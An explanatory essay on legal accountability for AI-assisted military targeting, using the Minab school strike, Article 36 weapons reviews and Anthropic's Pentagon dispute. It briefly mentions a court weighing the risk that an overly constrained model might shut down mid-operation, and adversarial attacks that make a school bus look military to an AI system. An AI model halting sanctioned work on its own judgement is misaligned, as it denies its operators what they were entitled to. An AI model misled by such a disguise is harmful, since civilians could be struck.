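A criminal court would have to look at each person separately. If an analyst in Washington warned a supervisor about the school several years ago, that would not prove that a commander at CENTCOM's headquarters in Florida knew, unless someone passed the warning on or the record showed how old it was. Superior responsibility would not help much either, because CENTCOM's commander does not control DIA analysts, and keeping poor records is not a war crime.

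Gbele notes, however, that commanders must assess how reliable their intelligence is, so what the software displayed could be important evidence. If the screen showed that nobody had reviewed the building since 2015, an officer who approved the strike without further checks would find it hard to deny knowing about the risk. If the screen showed only a marker labelled "military", the officer would have a better defence, and investigators would need to ask who decided to leave out the review date.

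The nearest precedent suggests that prosecution is unlikely. In May 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav military supply office. An intelligence officer had doubted the target, but the strike went ahead.

A committee that advised the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor thought it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible for the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, because officials of another agency had given them the wrong information. The United States paid China $28 million for the damage to the embassy, and the CIA dismissed one officer.

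The Minab case would be stronger if CENTCOM's own staff knew that the records were unreliable and used them anyway. Otherwise, the people who knew about the bad data may not be the ones who ordered the strike. According to the former analyst, DIA's leaders accepted the poor upkeep of the database. Their knowledge might therefore be the easiest to prove, but a prosecutor would struggle to show that they launched an attack.

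### How opacity and speed could make responsibility harder to assign

Woodcock and Dorsey argue that AI makes it harder to trace what information people had and what they ignored. A recommendation may draw on several databases and models, and the officer receiving it may not know which one supplied the decisive fact. Dorsey and Moffett add that if nobody can explain why a system recommended a target, neither the victims nor the soldiers who used the system can fully understand what happened.

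Dorsey does not say that responsibility disappears. She and Woodcock write that AI "does not eliminate legal responsibility, but increasingly complicates its attribution".

Minab is not yet a good example of this problem, because Bloomberg's sources could describe how the old label reached the target list and the Pentagon could interview the people involved. So far, government secrecy has limited what the public knows more than the software has.

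Woodcock and Dorsey also worry that fast targeting could change the legal standard itself. Suppose a team once spent a day checking each target, and most commanders now approve one after two minutes. Lawyers who ask what a reasonable commander would have done may look at what commanders usually do, and two minutes may start to seem reasonable. Lawyers may also decide that longer checks are not "feasible" because they would slow the campaign. Mistakes that once counted as careless would then look like honest accidents. This could weaken state responsibility as well as criminal liability, because a reasonable mistake may not breach the rule of distinction.

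They present this as a risk, and the evidence from Minab is mixed. The legal standard does not have to follow common practice, since a court can find a whole profession careless. The UN mission did not accept the speed of the opening attack as an excuse. CENTCOM has also tightened its targeting procedures since the strike and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. But courts rarely rule on individual strikes, so armed forces mostly apply the reasonable-commander standard to themselves. This makes it easier for the standard to loosen gradually without outsiders noticing.

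### Warification

Dorsey and Moffett call a broader version of this process "warification", a word they introduced in an article for the *Yearbook of International Humanitarian Law*. They use it for a process in which parties to a conflict put pressure on how people interpret the law, until the interpretation departs from the law's original purpose. More people, places and technologies then become acceptable targets or tools of war. Dorsey and Moffett distinguish this from "lawfare", the use of law to gain a strategic or operational advantage.

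AI could help widen the category of lawful targets by giving staff new reasons to suspect someone. A system might flag a vehicle because it moves unusually, or a building because both civilians and suspected fighters live there. If staff get used to treating such flags as enough to justify an attack, they have widened the category without anyone openly proposing a new rule.

The Minab strike fits this idea poorly because staff reportedly got the facts about the building wrong, not the law on targeting schools. The reported standard allowance of civilian deaths in Gaza is a better example, because it would have stretched the proportionality rule itself.

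Warification is also a broad term. Dorsey and Moffett apply it to attacks on drug traffickers and data centres as well as to AI targeting. It usefully names a trend, but it does not help a court decide whether a particular interpretation has gone too far.

### Did human warfare already have an accountability gap?

Kevin Jon Heller, an international criminal lawyer, argued in 2023 that people who worry about an accountability gap overlook how often human mistakes already go unpunished. He was writing about autonomous weapons, but his argument also applies to decision-support systems. A soldier who mistakes a civilian vehicle for an enemy tank and attacks it does not commit a war crime. Heller thinks machine errors are a special concern only if they create a larger gap than human soldiers' errors do, and he expects machines to misidentify fewer targets.

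American practice gives him some support. In 2015, a US aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 personnel but brought no criminal charges. It said the attack was not a war crime because the crew had not known they were firing on a hospital.

Marta Bo (2025) replied to Heller in the *Harvard National Security Journal* with *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*. She accepts that the gap exists but denies that it is inevitable. She attributes it partly to criminal law's focus on intended harm and partly to a lack of political will to deal with unintended harm.

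She also doubts that anyone can make Heller's comparison. Good statistics on human targeting errors are lacking, and most military AI works with people, so human and machine errors are hard to separate. She notes that pilots continued to take the blame for accidents even as automated systems took over more of the flying. Courts could make the same mistake by blaming the last officer to approve a target. Bo expects criminal law to focus more on failures of supervision and risks that people could have foreseen.

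Bo is right that the comparison is difficult, but Heller's legal point is still correct. If a human analyst had given the commander the same wrong information about Minab, the commander could have offered the same defence.

AI could still enlarge the gap by increasing the number of strikes. Suppose a force without AI makes 100 strikes and hits the wrong building in two of them. With AI, its error rate falls from 2% to 1%, but it makes 500 strikes and hits the wrong building in five. If nobody answers for any of these mistakes, the gap has grown even though targeting has become more accurate. If the force had made only 100 strikes with AI, the gap would have shrunk.

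Others blame ordinary targeting failures more than AI. Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor whom Bo quotes, has written that errors in data, equipment, communication and proportionality assessments "compound each other, sometimes leading to cascading failures". At Minab, without Maven, the old record would still have been in the database and the civilian-harm specialists would still have been absent.

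Woodcock and Dorsey largely agree, since they object to treating AI as a separate source of error. But the more the strike resulted from poor records and staff cuts, the more responsibility lies with the officials who set priorities and budgets. Those officials would be hard to hold accountable under war-crimes law or through a review that examined only the software.

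## What does Dorsey want states and companies to do?

Investigators usually examine a targeting system after people have died, but Shoker and Dorsey want governments to do more of this work before deploying it. They argue that a state should first show that its forces can use the system lawfully, with evidence that others can verify. The companies that build the system should give the state the information it needs.

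Part of this demand is based on the existing duty to verify targets, because a commander who does not know how often a system is wrong can hardly judge how much checking its recommendations need. The rest is a proposal for new policy, since Additional Protocol I does not require states to publish proof that their equipment works.

The proof also cannot be complete because, as Assaad and Dorsey accept, it is almost impossible to assemble data covering every aspect of a battlefield. A realistic standard would require evidence that a system works well enough under stated conditions, and would forbid its use in other conditions until it had been tested in them.

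### Company red lines

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), objected to the surveillance as a threat to basic liberties, even where current law allows it. He objected to the weapons because today's models were not reliable enough to run them, though he wrote that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence.

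The Pentagon wanted permission to use Anthropic's models "for any lawful purpose", according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a god complex* (2026). DW reported that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, or in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that the company's restrictions could compromise military operations.

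In March, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority took seriously the risk that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation. Anthropic then asked the court to reconsider (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to rehear the case.

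Shoker and Dorsey think the argument is about the wrong systems. Amodei's statement lists intelligence analysis and operational planning among the uses Anthropic supports. The Pentagon could therefore respect both limits and still use Claude to help rank targets faster than anyone could check them. The Pentagon's phrase "any lawful purpose" does not solve this problem, because it leaves open who checks that a use is lawful, and how.

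Anthropic's approach can be defended on practical grounds, because a company can fairly easily write a ban on a whole category of weapon into a contract. "Enough human judgement" is hard to define, and a supplier may never see the classified operation in which officers exercised it. A ban on fully autonomous weapons is also compatible with stricter rules for everything else. The criticism is therefore strongest against companies that treat their red lines as evidence that the rest of their military work is responsible.

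### Does Article 36 cover software that only recommends?

The Article 36 duty to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare applies in peacetime as well as in war. Reviewers can reject an item, approve it, or approve it with conditions.

Bo and Dorsey say decision-support software does not "squarely" fit those three terms, because it doesn't fire anything and much of it also has civilian uses. They still want legal reviews of the software because it can contribute to attacks much as a weapon does, and because armed forces could reprogram some systems to act semi-autonomously.

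Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, finds a firmer legal basis. He uses a common definition of "means of warfare" as equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. Lavender, the Gospel and Where's Daddy? meet this definition because they help people find targets, even though humans make the final decisions. The definition excludes software that only maps terrain or helps a pilot navigate.

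Buchan's reading fits the known targeting systems better than Bo and Dorsey's more hesitant one. It also gives a workable rule for when general-purpose software needs a review. He writes that surveillance software built for the police needs one once a state decides it could be useful in war. By the same reasoning, a language model that summarises supply reports would need one when officers start using it to nominate targets. He adds that a state buying a system must conduct its own review rather than rely on the seller's assurances, which supports Shoker and Dorsey's demand that companies supply information.

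The larger problem is that the countries whose systems worry Dorsey most do not accept a legal duty to review weapons. The United States reviews them as a matter of policy but denies that Article 36 is customary law. It also reviews only "weapons or weapons systems", so a targeting program might escape review unless lawyers treat it as an integral part of a weapon. Israel praises legal reviews but has not said that customary law requires them. Buchan cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to carry them out. According to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, lawyers do not generally regard Article 36 as customary law. This makes it hard to defend Assaad and Dorsey's suggestion that it "arguably" binds every country.

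Buchan finds another basis for a duty to check new equipment in Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which the United States and Israel have both joined. Article 1 obliges states to respect the law of war and ensure respect for it, and he thinks a state cannot do that without checking new equipment before using it. This duty would start later than the one in Article 36, which applies from the first study of a new system, and would cover only the law of war.

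### When should a state review a system again?

Assaad and Dorsey worry about what they call "intention creep". Operators adapted Project Maven's video-analysis tool for targeting, so a review of the original tool would not have covered its later use. They also argue that militaries may need to review machine-learning systems continuously because these systems can change after deployment. Buchan rejects continuous review and would require a new review only after a material change, such as defensive cyber software gaining the ability to attack an enemy's network.

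Both approaches would have required a fresh review of Maven, but they could differ over routine updates. Many deployed models do not learn from use, and change only when the developer releases a new version. A new version of an image-recognition model might be more accurate overall but mistake ambulances for military trucks more often. Its function would be the same, so officials might not consider the change material. Repeating a fixed set of tests after each update would reveal the problem, and the lawyers would need to step in only when the results got worse.

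Assaad and Dorsey acknowledge that reviews have a more basic limit. Lavender and the Gospel could in principle have passed one, because reviewers assess a system's expected use, not every possible misuse. Reviewers might approve a program on the assumption that analysts will investigate each name, and a unit might then spend only 20 seconds on each.

Buchan proposes attaching conditions to the approval and putting them in the rules that commanders follow. His example is an armed robotic vehicle that can reliably tell soldiers from civilians only at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather. The reviewer would give commanders a checklist of those limits. For a program like Lavender, a condition could require analysts to read specific evidence before approving a target. If a commander later dropped that step, the written condition would help show that they knew the risk.

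### Why a benchmark score is not enough

A benchmark measures how many of a fixed set of tasks a model gets right. Shoker and Dorsey want governments to also test everything around the model, including the data, the screen, the people using it, the chain of command and the speed at which they work.

Suppose a model is right about 95% of the sites it labels as military, so 50 out of 1,000 are civilian. A team with time to check each recommendation catches 40 of the mistakes and approves ten wrong targets. A team working in a hurry catches only five and approves 45, although the model's benchmark score is the same.

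Shoker and Dorsey say that the leading AI companies set most of their own safety standards, and that compliance with the law of war is not one of the tests used to decide whether a model is safe to sell. They want tests of how people use the software under pressure, including whether users trust it too much or lose their own skills. A useful exercise would have officers use the real interface with false targets added to the list, and measure how many of those targets they reject at different speeds.

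They also want independent auditors to examine both the software and how people work with it, and enough disclosure for the public to scrutinise the results. They do not say who the auditors should be or which documents a government should release. Bo and Dorsey's earlier questions suggest some of what those documents might cover, such as how developers build the profiles that mark someone as a target and how well the system can explain a recommendation.

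Assaad and Dorsey spread the work over four stages of a system's life:

- **Plan:** identify the legal duties at the start, and consider a "system card" that records issues specific to the system.
- **Design:** require explanations of the system's outputs and records that an auditor can check.
- **Develop:** test whether the system is technically sound and complies with the relevant law.
- **Deploy:** train operators in both the software and their legal responsibilities.

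They also want people to keep the authority to question or override the software at every stage of targeting. They want states to make proof of compliance a condition of purchase. That condition may be their most practical proposal, because a government can put it in a contract without waiting for a treaty.

Their design rule is harder to apply. They consider "black-box" models, whose reasoning nobody can examine, unsuited to military decisions. Taken literally, this rule would exclude many modern neural networks, including language models. Buchan would instead require technical experts to show that a system is explainable, predictable and secure, and restrict its use if they cannot. A military could also ask for less, such as a list of the records behind each recommendation and the date when someone last checked them.

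Assaad and Dorsey also concede that engineers arguably cannot build the proportionality judgement into software. Their phrase "lawful by design" therefore has to mean a system that gives people the information, time and authority to make that judgement themselves, not one that guarantees lawful attacks.

### Pauses, past cases and checks after a strike

In her article for the *International Review of the Red Cross*, Dorsey asks armed forces to build pauses for legal decisions into the targeting cycle. The length of each pause would depend on the risk.

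She also wants commanders trained to judge civilian harm by comparison with past cases instead of numerical thresholds. Officers would study what an earlier commander expected, what the strike actually did, and how the new situation differs. Lawyers reason from precedent in a similar way, but there are few court rulings on strikes, and militaries keep many records secret. If the training cases were mainly strikes that a military had excused, officers could learn to excuse similar ones.

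Third, Dorsey proposes comparing the harm planners predicted with the harm investigators later found. Suppose planners expected two civilian deaths in each of ten strikes on fuel depots, and investigators found an average of six because the fuel exploded. Planners should then raise their estimates for the next depot or choose another way to attack it.

The comparison works only if the estimate and the later report measure the same things. If the estimate covers only people killed by the blast and the report includes patients who died when a hospital lost power, the gap between them may be a poor measure of the estimate's quality. Dorsey wants both to cover wider harm, such as displacement and lost livelihoods, and would draw on reports from affected communities and non-governmental organisations. These comparisons would also provide evidence missing from the debate over whether AI improves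 the estimates.

### Does AI make strikes more precise?

Shoker and Dorsey contrast claims of precision with Airwars' count of nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in 40 days. The count shows how much harm the war did, but it cannot show how much AI added to or reduced that harm. It does not separate strikes in which software proposed the target from other strikes, and it cannot show how many civilians would have died if the same forces had planned the same campaign by hand.

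Shoker and Dorsey liken the tempo in Iran to that of the 2003 "shock and awe" campaign in Iraq, which they say killed an average of 300 civilians a day. Airwars' total for Iran works out at about 42 a day. The lower rate is weak evidence that AI makes strikes more precise, because the Iraq war included a ground invasion and the two counts may use different methods.

Better evidence would come from records of individual strikes. These would need to show whether software proposed the target, what harm it predicted, how long people spent checking the target and what happened afterwards. Researchers could then compare similar strikes planned with and without AI. They would also have to consider the total number of strikes, because AI may increase it.

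The Pentagon's claim of a 97% time saving in checking civilian surroundings measures speed, not accuracy. The figure comes from a report to Congress, which Shoker and Dorsey cite, on two tools from the department's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence: a "civilian environment layer" for Maven and an AI assistant called AskSage. With that saving, ten hours of work would take 18 minutes, which could let staff check places they would otherwise ignore.

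The same report describes heavy cuts at the centre that built the tools. Shoker and Dorsey write that it lost about two-thirds of its staff in 2025, falling from roughly 40 people to nine, although those numbers would mean a loss of more than three-quarters. Either way, far fewer specialists remained to test whether the faster checks were accurate. Hegseth has also ordered a second "ruthless review" of the military's legal corps, whose lawyers advise commanders on targeting.

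These cuts are stronger evidence for Dorsey's argument than the death toll is. They make it harder for the Pentagon to show that AI made strikes more precise, though they do not prove that it reduced precision.

### Secrecy, delay and the cost of waiting

Governments have good reasons to keep some test results secret. Buchan describes attacks that alter an object to fool an AI system, such as making a school bus look like a military vehicle. A published list of a system's weaknesses would help an enemy do this. States could still publish their testing methods and give the sensitive results to independent auditors with security clearance. Australia has already published a guide to its legal reviews, and France has proposed that states exchange information about their procedures.

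Requiring proof that a tool works before using it could also slow the learning that makes it safer. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recommend putting decision-support tools into command centres during real operations, so that users gain experience and engineers get feedback. They also recommend sending specialist evaluation teams to the military commands. Their proposal conflicts with Shoker and Dorsey's if the tools influence strikes before anyone has shown that they work. One compromise would be to run a new tool alongside an existing team during a real operation and compare its recommendations with the team's, without letting the tool affect decisions.

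Delay can also lead to deaths, for example if a missile launcher fires on a force's soldiers or nearby civilians before the force attacks it. Militaries often describe combat as a loop in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts, with the faster side gaining an advantage. Bo and Dorsey, citing critics of this model, reply that it suits air combat better than fighting in cities. They argue that "tactical patience" can help commanders see more and find better options. This argument is persuasive when the target is a building, but less so when it is a launcher that will be gone in ten minutes.

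Dorsey accepts that protective tools may exist, and delay could also keep such a tool from the people it might save. Automatically exempting these tools would still be risky, because a map that wrongly shows a building as empty could encourage a commander to bomb it. A military could test protective tools first and deploy them sooner if they pass.

### What have governments adopted?

Dorsey wants states to discuss decision support in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security. She also favours the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. In 2024, she and Bo pointed to the related REAIM summits, where governments discuss responsible military AI.

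She and Bo would not add the subject to the UN talks on autonomous weapons, because they fear it could hold up the progress states have made. Those talks work by consensus, so another disputed subject would give reluctant governments one more reason to block an agreement. The General Assembly can adopt a resolution by majority vote, but its resolutions on military AI do not bind states.

The first of these resolutions, 79/239 of December 2024, affirmed that international law applies to military AI throughout a system's life and asked the Secretary-General to collect views. Decision support is now on the UN agenda, as Dorsey wanted, but there are no binding rules.

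The other international commitments are voluntary too. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration that covers decision-support systems and calls for legal reviews, testing and training. At the REAIM summit in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a declaration on military AI, but the United States and China did not.

Domestic AI laws offer little help. The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. Illinois has passed a law requiring large AI developers to assess "catastrophic risks", but Shoker and Dorsey say such frameworks have focused on dangers like cyberattacks and biological weapons and left out software that helps armies choose targets.
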